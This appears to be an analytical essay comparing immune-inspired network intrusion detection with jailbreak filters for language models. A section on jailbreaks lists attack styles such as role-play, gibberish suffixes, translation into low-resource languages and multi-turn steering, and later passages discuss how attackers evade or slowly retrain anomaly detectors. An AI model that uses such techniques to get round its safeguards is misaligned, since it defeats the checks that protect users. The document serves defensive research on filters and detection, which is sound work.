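# Why immune-inspired anomaly detection struggled on computer networks, and whether jailbreak filters will repeat its failures

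## Intrusion detection, immune systems and jailbreak filters

An intrusion detection system is software that watches a computer or a network and raises an alarm when it classifies some activity as an attack. From 1994 onward, some computer scientists modelled such systems on the vertebrate immune system, which copes with germs it has never encountered before. Some of their detectors learned what normal activity looks like and flagged everything else. Later ones looked for signs of damage, following danger theory in immunology. The results were disappointing because the detectors took too much computing, they raised too many false alarms, and their good scores on test data did not carry over to real networks.

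Since 2023, researchers have used a closely related idea to protect language models from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. Their filters flag a prompt if it differs from ordinary prompts or resembles an attack the filter has stored. A few of these filters are also described in immune-system terms, and the problems that immune-inspired detection had on computer networks may recur.

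### Signatures and anomalies

*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), a handbook for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the basic terms. Some intrusion detection systems monitor the traffic on part of a network. Others monitor a single machine's logs, running programs and file changes. Both kinds send alarms to an administrator, who then has to find out whether they are real.

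Signature detection flags activity that matches a stored description of a known attack. The handbook's example is an e-mail with the subject line "Free pictures!" and an attachment called freepics.exe, which identify a known piece of malware. The check only compares strings, so it takes little computation, but it misses the malware if an attacker renames the file freepics2.exe.

Anomaly detection software watches ordinary activity for some days or weeks, builds a profile of it, and then flags whatever departs from that profile. For example, if web traffic normally takes up 13 percent of the bandwidth at the edge of an office network during working hours, the system raises an alarm when the share climbs far above that. It can therefore detect attacks that nobody has seen before.

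A deviation flagged by an anomaly detector may not be an attack. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run during the training period, its first run looks like a serious deviation. They also warn that an attack under way during training becomes part of the detector's profile of normal activity. If the profile keeps updating to stay current, an attacker can increase malicious activity slowly enough that the detector accepts it as normal.

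Nearly twenty years later, the trade-off looks much the same. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) describes signature systems as unable to detect uncatalogued attack variants, and anomaly-based systems as more general but more prone to false alarms. It adds that attackers can craft traffic that the learned model treats as normal.

### How T cells learn to leave the body alone

T cells are white blood cells that recognise infection by binding to peptides, short fragments of protein that other cells display on their surfaces. Each T cell carries only one kind of receptor, so the body needs an enormous variety of T cells. *How the Immune System Recognizes the Myriad of Antigens* (Akiba, 2026) explains that a developing T cell joins randomly selected gene segments and adds or deletes a few letters of DNA at the joints, so the body doesn't need a separate gene for each receptor. *Computer Immunology* (Forrest,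 Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) cited estimates that the immune system must be able to detect as many as 10<sup>16</sup> patterns, using only about 10<sup>5</sup> genes, which must also build the rest of the body.

Some random receptors fit the body's own proteins. The thymus, an organ above the heart, removes most of the T cells that carry them. In a process called negative selection, cells in the thymus display a wide range of the body's own peptides, and any developing T cell that binds strongly to them dies. The thymus separately kills T cells that cannot recognise the body's display molecules at all, since they would be useless. Forrest and colleagues put the share of immature cells that survive the whole process at 2 percent, and noted that nobody knew how much of the loss came from negative selection. The surviving T cells do not target any particular germ, but most do not bind to the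 body's own proteins, so whatever one does bind to is probably foreign.

The thymus lets some self-reactive cells through, and Akiba describes further controls that act on them elsewhere in the body. A T cell that binds its target without receiving a second, confirming signal becomes inert, and regulatory T cells suppress others. When these controls fail, a person can develop an autoimmune disease such as type 1 diabetes, lupus or multiple sclerosis.

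The last piece of biology is immune memory. T cells that meet their target multiply, and most of them die after the infection, but a small fraction persist as memory cells. *The interaction of innate immune and adaptive immune system*, a review, defines immune memory as a faster and more effective response when the same target returns. The second response can be so quick that the patient notices no symptoms. The body therefore has a slow, general defence against new germs and a fast, specific one against germs it has already met.

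### Why security researchers liked the idea

"Self–Nonself Discrimination in a Computer" (1994) started the field. Somayaji writes in *Learning from the Immune System* that nobody had previously built a computer defence from specific models of human immunity. "Self" means the normal data to be protected, and "nonself" means everything else. The paper's negative selection algorithm imitates the thymus by making detectors at random and throwing away those that match self.

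*Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) argued that in practice nobody specifies a security policy correctly, writes programs without faults or configures a system properly, and that even if someone did, the next change to the machine would undo it. The immune system was an appealing model because it works tolerably well even though its parts are unreliable and short-lived.

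Its main appeal was that it could detect attacks never seen before, which signature detection could not, and that the work could be spread over many machines. Each detector covers a small part of nonself, so an administrator can divide a set of detectors among many computers, and the network as a whole still has good coverage. Forrest and colleagues pointed out that a description of self is harder to divide, because every machine needs a nearly complete copy or the machines must constantly compare results. Giving each site different detectors was also attractive, since an attacker who evaded detection at one site might still be caught at the next.

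Forrest and colleagues still had to decide what counted as self, and they considered network packets, patterns of memory access and even typing rhythms. For one of their two prototypes, they chose short sequences of system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, such as "open this file" or "read from it". For example, a normal run might make seven calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap (mmap maps a file into memory). Sliding a window three calls wide along this run gives five triples, four of them distinct, and those four go on a list of normal behavior. If the last "read" changes to "mmap", two of the new run's five triples are not on the list, a mismatch of 40 percent.

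In normal use, the mail program sendmail produced only 891 distinct sequences of six system calls. Real intrusions into sendmail and two other programs produced mismatches of roughly 1 to 20 percent over the run, which Forrest and colleagues regarded as clear detection.

The same article compared the normal behaviour of one program with the list for a different program, and found mismatches of 40 to 80 percent. By this measure, a harmless but unfamiliar program looked much more abnormal than an attack. Nobody would deploy the detector that way, but the comparison shows that the detector measures unfamiliarity rather than harm. The article also reports that when the printing program lpr was recorded in everyday use, its list of normal sequences roughly doubled, from 171 after one month to 354 after four. Most of the growth came from network errors under heavy load. Nothing hostile had happened,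 but the first month's recording had missed much of the program's normal behaviour.

The founders of the field knew that false alarms were a danger. Forrest and colleagues pointed to autoimmune diseases as cases of the immune system "confusing self with other", and observed that a computer's self also changes legitimately, such as when it gets new users or new programs. Somayaji and colleagues explicitly equated autoimmune responses with "false alarms", and expected a censoring step like the one in the thymus to prevent them. They also conceded, in a parenthesis, that a system able to adapt to changing behaviour would be open to "training" by malicious users. Forrest and colleagues preferred missing some attacks to raising false alarms, because another layer of defence might catch what the first missed. They called their results preliminary, and were still collecting data on false alarms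 from live systems.

### Jailbreaks and the filters against them

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, defines the attack formally. An attacker with a harmful objective *G* writes a prompt *P*, and the model returns a response *R*. The jailbreak works if a judge finds that *R* meets *G*. Because a model's responses vary from one attempt to the next, the attacker looks for the prompt most likely to succeed.

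Jailbreak prompts have little in common. People write some by hand, often as role-play. Search programs produce others, including requests that end in a string of gibberish. Some attackers translate the request into a language in which the model's safety training is weaker, such as Zulu, or split it into innocent-looking pieces. Others begin a friendly conversation and steer it towards the harmful topic over several turns. This variety matters for any filter that flags unusual input, because a polite question in the fourth turn of a conversation may not be unusual, even though a string of gibberish is.

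A jailbreak filter is a component that tries to detect such attacks from outside the model's own training. (The literature often says "guardrail".) Wang and colleagues distinguish filters by where they sit, and *HE-Guardrail* (2026) uses the same division:

- at the input, where the filter reads the prompt before the model does;
- inside the model, where it reads signals that arise while the model processes the prompt;
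- at the output, where it reads the response before the user does.

The signals inside the model are usually hidden states. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the text at one of those layers. Filters often use the hidden state at the last token, the final word or word fragment of the prompt, because the model has processed the whole prompt only at that point. For example, one of the comparison methods in *SALLIE* (2026) uses the last token's hidden state at each of layers 1 to 24.

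A filter can also combine checks outside and inside the model it protects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter for Anthropic's language model Claude that pairs a separate classifier with a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of Claude's internal numbers. The errors of the probe and the classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. This is modest evidence for the layered defence that Forrest and colleagues admired in the body.

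Many jailbreak filters are classifiers trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, and are not based on immunology. Two other designs are much more similar to the immune-inspired detectors of the 1990s.

An anomaly-based filter flags prompts that are unlike ordinary ones. FrameShield, the filter in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), is a simple example. For about 1,200 benign prompts, its designers extracted the part of the model's internal representations that reflects how a prompt frames its request. They then measured how far new prompts fell outside the benign pattern and flagged those beyond the 95th percentile. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko et al., 2026) lists anomaly detection among the established families of jailbreak defence.

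A memory-based filter compares a prompt with a growing store of past attacks, or of rules drawn from them. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes one in explicitly immunological terms. It treats the hidden states of an incoming prompt as antigens, the molecules that immune cells recognise, and the stored states of earlier attacks and harmless requests as antibodies. After classifying each prompt, the filter adds the new case to its memory. *AgentAntibody* (2026) offers an "adaptive immune system" for AI agents and cites the 1994 paper. It targets prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, rather than jailbreaks in the strict sense.

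A classic intrusion detection system sends its alarm to an administrator, who can dismiss it. A jailbreak filter normally acts on its own alarm by replacing the model's answer with a refusal, so a false alarm denies an answer to a user who asked for something harmless.

### Four measures of error

The same four numbers describe both kinds of system. Imagine a filter that reads 1,000 prompts, 20 of them attacks (the figures are invented).

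| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless prompts | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All prompts | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The *detection rate*, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 18 of 20 (90 percent). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 49 of 980 (5 percent). An alarm line at the 95th percentile of scores for harmless prompts gives exactly this rate, because 5 percent of those scores lie above it. The *base rate* is the share of all prompts that are attacks, here 2 percent. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 18 of 67 (about 27 percent).

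People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. In the table, the false-positive rate is 5 percent but 73 percent of alarms are false, because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks. The gap widens as attacks become rarer, and *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) still calls the base rate the central difficulty of intrusion detection.

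### What might carry over

Some of the immune-inspired detectors' failures may have come from particular algorithms. Generating detectors at random and discarding most of them is inefficient, and a window of six system calls captures little of what a program is doing. A jailbreak filter does not have to use either method. It can use a model's hidden states, which carry far more information about a prompt than system calls carry about a program, so it might separate hostile inputs from merely unusual ones where the old detectors could not.

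Other causes do not obviously depend on the algorithm. Attacks are rare, and harmless behaviour is varied and keeps changing, as the printing program's did over its four months. An attacker can also find out what the detector flags and send something else. The question is therefore which causes of the earlier failure were specific to the algorithms of the time, and which would affect any attempt to detect rare, deliberate attacks by how unusual they look.

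## Negative selection, from file checking to network traffic (1994–2005)

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) introduced the first negative selection algorithm in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*. They used it to detect changes to files, such as those made when a virus attaches itself to a program. This is much easier than intrusion detection because the software can read the whole of self from the disk before it generates any detectors, whereas nobody has a complete copy of a network's normal traffic.

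### The 1994 algorithm

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Cut the protected file into strings of equal length. These are the self strings.
2. Make a random string of the same length and compare it with every self string.
3. If it matches any of them, throw it away. Otherwise keep it as a detector. Return to step 2 until there are enough detectors.
4. From then on, keep comparing the file with the detectors. If a detector ever matches, the file has changed.

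The paper's first example uses 4-bit strings and counts two strings as matching only if they are identical. The 32-bit file 0010 1000 1001 0000 0100 0010 1001 0011 splits into eight self strings. Of four random strings, 1000 and 1001 already occur in the file, so the algorithm discards them and keeps 0111 and 0101 as detectors. If a virus later changes the file's last string from 0011 to 0111, the detector 0111 matches it.

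Exact matching is impractical for longer strings, because a random 32-bit detector has about one chance in four billion of being identical to a given altered string. Each detector therefore has to match many strings, so Forrest and colleagues took a looser rule from theoretical immunology, in which two strings match if they agree in at least *r* contiguous positions. Increasing *r* reduces the number of strings each detector matches.

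Their second example sets *r* = 2 and protects the strings 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The random strings 1000 and 1100 both end in 00, like the self string 0000, so they go. The string 1101 survives:

| Self string | Places where 1101 agrees with it | Two in a row? |
|---|---|---|
| 1011 | first, fourth | no |
| 0111 | second, fourth | no |
| 0011 | fourth | no |
| 0000 | third | no |

Suppose 0000 now changes to 0100. The detector 1101 agrees with the new string in the second and third places, and raises an alarm. If 0000 changes to 1000 instead, the detector agrees with the new string only in the first and third places, and misses the change.

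Adding more detectors would not help detect 1000. Any string that matches it under this rule must begin with 10, like the self string 1011, or have 00 in the middle or at the end, like 0000, so the algorithm would discard it. In *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*, D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997) call a nonself string that no valid detector can match a hole, and prove that holes exist for a large class of matching rules. Checking all sixteen 4-bit strings by hand shows that 1101 is the only valid detector in this example and that four of the twelve nonself strings are holes. An example this small exaggerates the problem, but it shows two ways in which holes arise. Every pair of neighbouring bits in 1000 occurs in the same position in some self string. The other three holes, 0010, 0110 and 1010, end in 10, which no self string does, but any detector ending in 10 has 01 or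 11 in the middle and so matches a self string there.

### What a detector costs

Forrest and colleagues worked out how many detectors a file needs, and how many random strings the algorithm must try to get them. Let *m* be the number of symbols in the alphabet (2 for bits), and *l* the length of the strings. The probability that two random strings match is approximately

*P*<sub>M</sub> ≈ *m*<sup>−*r*</sup> [(*l* − *r*)(*m* − 1)/*m* + 1].

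For 32-bit strings and *r* = 8, this gives 13/256, or about 0.051. The exact value is 0.0502, so each detector covers roughly a twentieth of all possible strings.

If one detector misses a random changed string with probability 1 − *P*<sub>M</sub>, then *N*<sub>R</sub> independent detectors all miss it with probability (1 − *P*<sub>M</sub>)<sup>*N*<sub>R</sub></sup>, which is close to *e*<sup>−*P*<sub>M</sub>*N*<sub>R</sub></sup>. Setting this equal to the failure rate one will accept, *P*<sub>f</sub>, and solving for the number of detectors gives

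*N*<sub>R</sub> = −ln *P*<sub>f</sub> / *P*<sub>M</sub>.

For a failure rate of 10 percent, that is 2.303/0.0502, or 46 detectors after rounding up. The formula does not include the size of the file, so in principle the same 46 detectors can protect a file of any size. The paper treats this as a major advantage.

The size of the file comes back in when the algorithm has to find those detectors. A random string survives only if it fails to match every one of the *N*<sub>S</sub> self strings, which happens with probability (1 − *P*<sub>M</sub>)<sup>*N*<sub>S</sub></sup>. The number of random strings needed is therefore

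*N*<sub>R0</sub> = *N*<sub>R</sub> / (1 − *P*<sub>M</sub>)<sup>*N*<sub>S</sub></sup>.

With 128 self strings, about one random string in 730 survives. The formula predicts 33,561 attempts to produce 46 detectors, and the average over 1,000 trials was 34,915. But 128 strings of 32 bits hold only 512 bytes of data. By the same formula, the number of attempts doubles with every 13 or 14 extra self strings, so protecting 256 strings (one kilobyte) takes about 24.5 million attempts, and protecting 512 takes about 13 trillion.

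Making the detectors more specific as the file grows avoids the exponential growth. Forrest and colleagues calculated that the number of attempts is smallest when *P*<sub>M</sub> is about 1/*N*<sub>S</sub>. Roughly 37 percent of random strings then survive, however large the file. But the first formula then gives about 2.3 detectors for every self string, so the detector set is no longer a fixed size and the method loses much of its appeal. Forrest and colleagues called the difficulty of generating detectors the method's major limitation, but noted that it also helps security, because an intruder who altered a file would struggle to produce a new set of detectors to suit the altered version. By 1997 D'haeseleer and colleagues had faster algorithms that construct valid detectors for this matching rule directly instead of guessing.

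In the trials with 128 random self strings, the 46 detectors caught 84.3 percent of single-string changes, below the 90.6 percent the formula predicts. Holes are one likely reason for the shortfall, since the formula does not include them and the miss rate tended to rise as the number of self strings grew.

### Catching a virus

The tests on real programs went much better. The Timid virus changes the first five bytes of a program file and appends about 300 bytes of its own code. Forrest and colleagues split more.com, a small program supplied with the DOS operating system, into 655 strings of 32 bits, then let the virus infect it. With *r* = 9, two detectors missed 27 percent of infections, five missed 11 percent and eight missed 1 percent. Ten detectors missed none in 100 trials.

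Timid is easy to detect because it leaves about 76 nonself strings in the file, and a detector only has to match one of them. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When a single instruction differed in a program compiled for another type of processor, 50 detectors caught the change in 38 percent of runs and 100 detectors caught it in 76 percent.

For 655 random self strings and *r* = 9, the formulas imply that finding ten detectors would take on the order of 100 million attempts, but the experiment needed only 7,274. Real programs contain repeated patterns, so their strings are more alike and rule out far fewer candidates than random strings would. The exponential formula is therefore a poor guide to any particular file. How badly negative selection scales depends on how orderly self is and how well the chosen encoding preserves that order.

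Forrest and colleagues wrote that the method works only if the file is clean when the algorithm makes the detectors, since it would otherwise treat a virus already present as self. The file must also be fairly stable, because every legitimate edit looks like an attack. The algorithm cannot detect deletions, or a virus built entirely from strings that already occur in the protected program, whatever their order. Forrest and colleagues thought such a virus would be very difficult to write, and proposed cutting the file into strings of a different length at each site, which would leave an attacker few strings common to all sites.

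If these conditions hold, the algorithm raises no false alarms, because the detectors match nothing in the original file and a match always means the file has changed. The 1994 paper does not include a false-alarm experiment, which would have been unnecessary.

### LISYS: from files to connections

Hofmeyr (1999), in *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security*, applied negative selection to a live network. His system, LISYS (for "lightweight intrusion detection system"), monitors the packets that open connections between computers. From each packet it records the two computers involved and the port, a number that identifies the service requested, such as e-mail or remote login. It encodes this in 49 bits: 8 for the computer inside the local network, 32 for the other computer, 1 for which of the two is the server, and 8 for the service. It ignores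 the content and amount of data the computers exchange after the connection opens. Self is the set of connections that normally occur.

Hofmeyr recorded 2.3 million connections over 50 days on a network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico, and removed about a third of them before testing. He excluded traffic to web and file-transfer servers because strangers connect to them every day, so a new connection there is not suspicious. He also excluded connections from dial-up users, whose addresses changed with each call, and one internal computer, which an administrator used to scan the others at random. The scanning was legitimate but looked just like an attack. The remaining 1.5 million connections contained only about 3,900 distinct strings.

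This filtering made the problem tractable by removing much of the traffic in which novelty is normal. Hofmeyr and Forrest acknowledge in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* that LISYS therefore cannot detect attacks on the web and file-transfer services it ignores.

The remaining self strings were so orderly that, at one setting, Hofmeyr needed only 4 attempts to generate each detector, compared with about 6,200 for random self strings. The problem was that the last seven days of the recording contained 137 harmless connections that had not appeared in the first 43 days. Hofmeyr estimated from the distribution of rare connections that it would take about 300 days to see every self string once. A detector that has survived six weeks of training can therefore still match a harmless connection in the seventh, and most of what LISYS adds to the 1994 algorithm is there to deal with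 this problem.

### The life of a detector

Each computer on the network has its own 100 detectors, with *r* = 12. A new detector is a random 49-bit string and is immature for its first four days. If it matches any connection during that time, LISYS deletes it and makes another. This is negative selection against live traffic instead of a stored file. It assumes that attacks are rare enough that a useful detector will seldom encounter one while immature.

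A mature detector raises an alarm only after accumulating ten matches. This *activation threshold* imitates the way a T cell responds only when enough of its receptors bind. The count decays by about one a day, so ten matches spread over several weeks do not trigger an alarm. The reasoning is that an attack usually makes many odd connections in quick succession, whereas harmless ones are more spread out. An attack launched from many places at once would not match any single detector often, so LISYS temporarily lowers the threshold for all the detectors on a computer whenever one of them registers a first match.

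When a detector reaches the threshold, LISYS notifies a human operator. If the operator confirms within a day that the connection was hostile, the detector can become a memory detector, which lives indefinitely and needs only one match to raise an alarm. If the operator does nothing, LISYS deletes the detector. In *Immunity by Design*, Hofmeyr and Forrest rejected having the operator report false alarms instead, for two reasons. False alarms are more common than real ones, so reporting them would be more work. An intruder who could send messages to the system could also label an attack as a false alarm and teach the system to tolerate it.

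The system also deletes ordinary detectors at random, after 14 days on average, and replaces them with new ones. The set can thus follow gradual changes in self, and an attacker who finds a gap cannot rely on it for long. Finally, each computer scrambles the 49 bits differently before comparing them, so a connection that is a hole on one computer may be detectable on another. In the plain 1994 scheme, sites that use the same strings and matching rule all have the same holes, even if their detectors differ.

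### The reported results

Hofmeyr and Forrest tested LISYS on seven real intrusions recorded on the same network. Most were scans, in which someone checks many computers or services for a weakness. In one, intruders had taken over an internal computer and used it to probe about 4,500 outside computers.

On the final week of recorded traffic, detectors without a threshold produced 74 false alarms a day. The threshold of ten cut this to 8, and human confirmation cut it to 4. In the best-known result, the full system detected all seven intrusions with an average of 1.76 false alarms a day. At 25,000 connections a day, that is about one for every 14,000 connections. Hofmeyr and Forrest noted that people in intrusion detection regarded fewer than ten false alarms a day as very low.

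The figure of 1.76 needs some care because it comes from simulated traffic. The 50 days of records were too short for the experiments, so Hofmeyr and Forrest drew connections at random from the records, in proportion to how often each had occurred. The simulated traffic could therefore include rare connections, but no harmless connection that was missing from the records. Hofmeyr's estimate implies that a real network would keep producing new harmless connections.

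The seven intrusions also suited the threshold, since each contained at least 36 nonself connections, well above the ten matches that a detector needs. Hofmeyr and Forrest acknowledged that an attacker could escape detection by making fewer connections or spacing them out, though this would take patience and skill.

They also reported results for individual mechanisms. Shortening the immature period from four days to half a day raised false alarms from 1.7 a day to 15. Human confirmation cut false alarms to about a third. Scrambling the bits differently on each computer improved detection up to threefold when the attack resembled self, but Hofmeyr found that it made no difference for random strings. To test memory, they presented LISYS with 1,000 artificial connections, and it detected 25 percent. When they presented the same connections 20 simulated days later, it detected 75 percent. The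 test therefore measured recall of identical attacks, not variants.

### Testing LISYS again

In *Revisiting LISYS* (2002), Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman tested a simplified version of LISYS on a new network of six computers behind a firewall. They left out memory, human confirmation and bit scrambling to see what the basic parts did. Longer training and higher thresholds again reduced false alarms. Between 1,000 and 2,000 detectors gave nearly all the coverage that any number could.

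Detection was patchier than in the first study. Balthrop and colleagues attacked the network with a free security scanner. In a group of five attacks, a denial-of-service attack and an attack on a file-transfer server stood out clearly from normal traffic, and they reported no such signal for the other three. A full port scan was unmistakable, but LISYS found nothing wrong in the first half of a sequence that opened with a stealthier scan. They also cited an informal survey of recent attacks which suggested that even a perfect system would detect at most about 40 percent of the common kinds if it saw only the packets that open connections. No improvement to the detectors could lift that ceiling, because the other attacks leave no trace in the 49 bits. (The article also replied to Kim and Bentley, who had concluded from their own tests that negative selection scaled too badly for network use.)

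In the most informative study, *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003) recorded 62 days of traffic on a network with 17 active machines and replayed it in its original order. This was a harder test than Hofmeyr's random draws because harmless anomalies also came in bursts, and the activation threshold relies on only attacks coming in bursts.

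They compared LISYS with about the simplest anomaly detector possible, a lookup table. It stored the 860 distinct connections seen in the first 30 days and flagged everything else. The table caught 97.7 percent of attack packets, at the price of 101.7 false alarms a day. LISYS caught 61.4 percent, with 4.1 false alarms a day. Over 120 runs with different random detectors, it did unevenly on the five attacks:

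| Attack | Attack packets | Runs (of 120) in which LISYS flagged at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall attack | 12 | 1 |
| Probe for little-used services | 27 | 99 |
| Probe of remote-login services | 56 | 83 |
| Denial of service | 284 | 119 |
| Attack on a file-transfer server | 576 | 109 |

An average run therefore detected between three and four of the five. False alarms averaged 4.1 a day, with a standard deviation of 3.87 across runs, so two sites with identical software and traffic could have had quite different false alarm rates.

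To get these results, Glickman and colleagues had raised the activation threshold from 10 matches to 100 and the immature period from 4 days to 20. They describe this as minimal tuning because it took three trial runs and left the other settings essentially unchanged. They concede that they tuned on data that included the attacks, which limits how well the figures can predict performance in a working installation. The threshold changed tenfold between two networks in the same university department, which suggests that an administrator could not install the detector without adjusting it.

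### Which parts did the work

Glickman and colleagues then added LISYS's mechanisms to the lookup table one at a time. An activation threshold reduced the table's false alarms, but once they fell below ten a day, its detection was far worse than LISYS's. Human feedback was more useful. Adding each false alarm to the table's list a day later reduced false alarms with no loss of detection. Approximate matching helped further, and the *r*-contiguous rule worked better than counting all the bits in common. With approximate matching and feedback, the table caught 80 to 98 percent of attack packets at around 20 false alarms a day. Glickman and colleagues wrote that anyone who could tolerate 20 a day should prefer the table, while LISYS was better for those who needed fewer than ten.

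They also tested LISYS with parts removed. Removing the memory detectors did not change its performance, probably because the attacks came only a day apart and the ordinary detectors were still primed from the previous one. Giving every computer the same scrambling did not significantly change average performance, but it made the runs more variable. When they also stopped the turnover of detectors, detection fell.

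By this point the stripped-down LISYS and the improved table were nearly the same algorithm and performed nearly alike. The main remaining difference was that LISYS stored detectors for nonself, while the table stored self. LISYS kept a small, statistically significant lead, which surprised Glickman and colleagues, who were unsure it would appear on other data. They tentatively suggested that LISYS responds to a run of similar anomalies because it counts matches separately for each detector, whereas the table counts all anomalies together.

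Negative selection, the idea that had started the field, therefore contributed little to accuracy. Most of the reduction in false alarms came from thresholds, approximate matching and a person's judgement, and the experiments with the table had just shown that all three can also be used with a list of normal connections. The remaining argument for negative detectors was the old one that they are easier to divide among many computers than such a list. Glickman and colleagues added that if one computer fails, a network with divided detectors misses some attacks, whereas one with a divided list would probably raise more false alarms. But this network didn't need to divide the list. Its 860 connections, at 49 bits each, take up just over five kilobytes, so every computer could have kept a full copy.

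## Why negative selection did not scale (2001–2011)

LISYS needed little computation because it recorded only which computers connected and for what service. In 2001, Kim and Bentley's *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* applied negative selection to much more detailed descriptions of connections. Each detector then took more than a minute to generate, and the detectors flagged recorded attacks hardly more often than normal traffic. Over the next ten years, researchers worked out how much of this failure came from the computation needed to generate detectors and how much had other causes.

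### Kim and Bentley's experiment

The data came from a public collection of packet headers. One recording, 15 to 20 minutes long, contained no attacks. Four others contained simulated attacks: forged sender addresses, password guessing, scanning, and hopping from one network to another.

Kim and Bentley wrote a program that grouped the packets into connections and described each connection by 33 features. These included addresses and ports, whether a port had known weaknesses, errors in the exchange that opens a connection, and the number of packets and kilobytes sent. The program divided each numerical feature into intervals, numbered 0 to 9, that held equal numbers of records. Each connection became a string of 33 digits.

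The recording was too short to profile individual machines, so Kim and Bentley sorted the connections into 13 classes. They ran the experiment on one of the smaller classes, 192 connections from inside the network to outside mail servers. They used 154 of these as self and kept 38 for testing.

A detector matched a connection if at least *r* neighbouring features agreed. For *r* = 4, Kim and Bentley calculated from the 1994 formulas that 955 attempts would yield 535 detectors, enough to catch 80 percent of nonself, but their program ran for a day without finding a valid detector. When they raised *r* to 9, finding a valid detector took an average of 2.6 attempts and about 70 seconds on a 400 MHz PC. Generating 1,000 detectors took 20 hours. The average results of five such runs were as follows:

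| Test data | Flagged by 100 detectors | Flagged by 1,000 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Four attack recordings | 9.5–11.1% | 14.1–15.9% |
| Random strings | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Unseen normal connections | 7.9% | 12.6% |

The last row covers only 38 connections, so 12.6 percent is between four and five per run. The attack figures are also hard to interpret because Kim and Bentley had no details of how the attacks worked, and a recording made during an attack probably contains many ordinary connections. The detectors may have caught more than 16 percent of the actual attack traffic. Even so, they flagged normal mail almost as often as connections in the attack recordings, and Kim and Bentley concluded that the detectors had completely failed to tell the two apart.

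### Was it 1,429 years?

Kim and Bentley are best known for an estimate of what better coverage would cost. To catch 80 percent of nonself, they wrote, they would need 643,775,165 detectors, which would take about 1,429 years to generate on the same computer. Their own printed formulas give a smaller number. With 10 possible digits, strings of length 33 and *r* = 9, the probability that a random detector matches a random string is

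*P*<sub>M</sub> ≈ 10<sup>−9</sup> × [(33 − 9) × 9/10 + 1] = 2.26 × 10<sup>−8</sup>.

A failure rate of 20 percent then requires

*N*<sub>R</sub> = −ln 0.2 / *P*<sub>M</sub> = 1.609 / (2.26 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 71 million detectors.

At 70 seconds each, that is about 5 billion seconds, or 158 years.

The discrepancy probably comes from a dropped decimal point. If *P*<sub>M</sub> is 25 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, one chance in a billion for each of the 25 places where a run of nine can start, the second formula gives 64,377,516.5. The published figure, 643,775,165, has the same digits without the decimal point.

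Even the corrected figure is a poor forecast, because the formula assumes that all digits are equally likely and independent. It predicts that 1,000 detectors will catch 0.002 percent of random strings, but Kim and Bentley measured 2.28 percent, about a thousand times as many. It also predicts that about one candidate detector in 290,000 will be eliminated for matching self, but in the experiment three in five were. Many of the features, such as the opening errors, probably take only a few distinct values, so several digits stand for the same value and matches are far more common. If every further detector covered as many random strings as the first thousand did on average, about 70,000 detectors would catch 80 percent, and generating them would take two months.

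The 70 seconds also seem too long. Checking 2.6 candidates against 154 self strings takes at most about 400 comparisons of 33 features, which a 400 MHz processor should finish in a fraction of a second. Most of the time was presumably overhead in this particular program.

The conclusion still holds, because the table supports it without extrapolation. With 1,000 detectors instead of 100, the system flagged four to five percentage points more of the attack traffic, but also almost five points more of the normal traffic. More detectors would not have helped, however quickly a computer could make them. Even the optimistic figure of two months covers only one of the 13 classes of traffic, recorded over 20 minutes.

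### How narrow was the self in LISYS?

Kim and Bentley thought LISYS had done well because it defined self so narrowly. LISYS could not detect attacks inside otherwise normal connections, such as a remote user gaining unauthorized access. Detecting such attacks takes more features, which make the strings longer and, at any workable setting, require many more detectors.

Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman wrote their retest of LISYS partly in reply to Kim and Bentley. *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection*, a review by Aickelin, Greensmith and Twycross, reports that the retest's only comment on scaling was that the system's sensitivity needed investigation before deployment. The retest therefore did not refute Kim and Bentley's main point. LISYS showed that negative selection was computationally feasible on 49-bit strings from a small, orderly network, which Kim and Bentley had not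 disputed.

Stibor (2006), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, made the same criticism much more forcefully. He had begun his doctorate hoping to build a working intrusion detector from negative selection, and ended it by advising others not to try. He objected that a simple firewall with a log could detect the kind of misuse that LISYS looked for. He also pointed out that the LISYS experiments had used few distinct strings as self. The training data of Balthrop and colleagues contained only 131.

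Stibor imagined 254 computers that each use 500 services on 254 outside servers, which makes about 32 million self strings. Finding a single valid 49-bit detector with *r* = 12 would then take about 10<sup>66,781</sup> attempts by the 1994 formula. Since there are only about 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> strings of 49 bits, this means that no valid detector would exist.

The example is unfair to LISYS, though, because the formula assumes random self strings, and these would be far from random. With only 254 outside servers, any 12-bit stretch of the outside address can take at most 254 of its 4,096 possible values, so most values remain available for detectors. Hofmeyr had already found that real connections needed far fewer attempts per detector than random strings. Stibor was right that the small self kept LISYS's computation low, but his number greatly exaggerates the computation a larger self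 would require.

### Holes

Even an unlimited supply of detectors leaves holes, which are nonself strings that no valid detector can match. Stibor gives an example with six self strings of five bits: 01011, 01100, 01110, 10010, 10100 and 11100. His detectors are *r*-chunks, which specify *r* neighbouring symbols at a fixed position and ignore the rest. With *r* = 3, the holes are 10011, 01010 and 11110.

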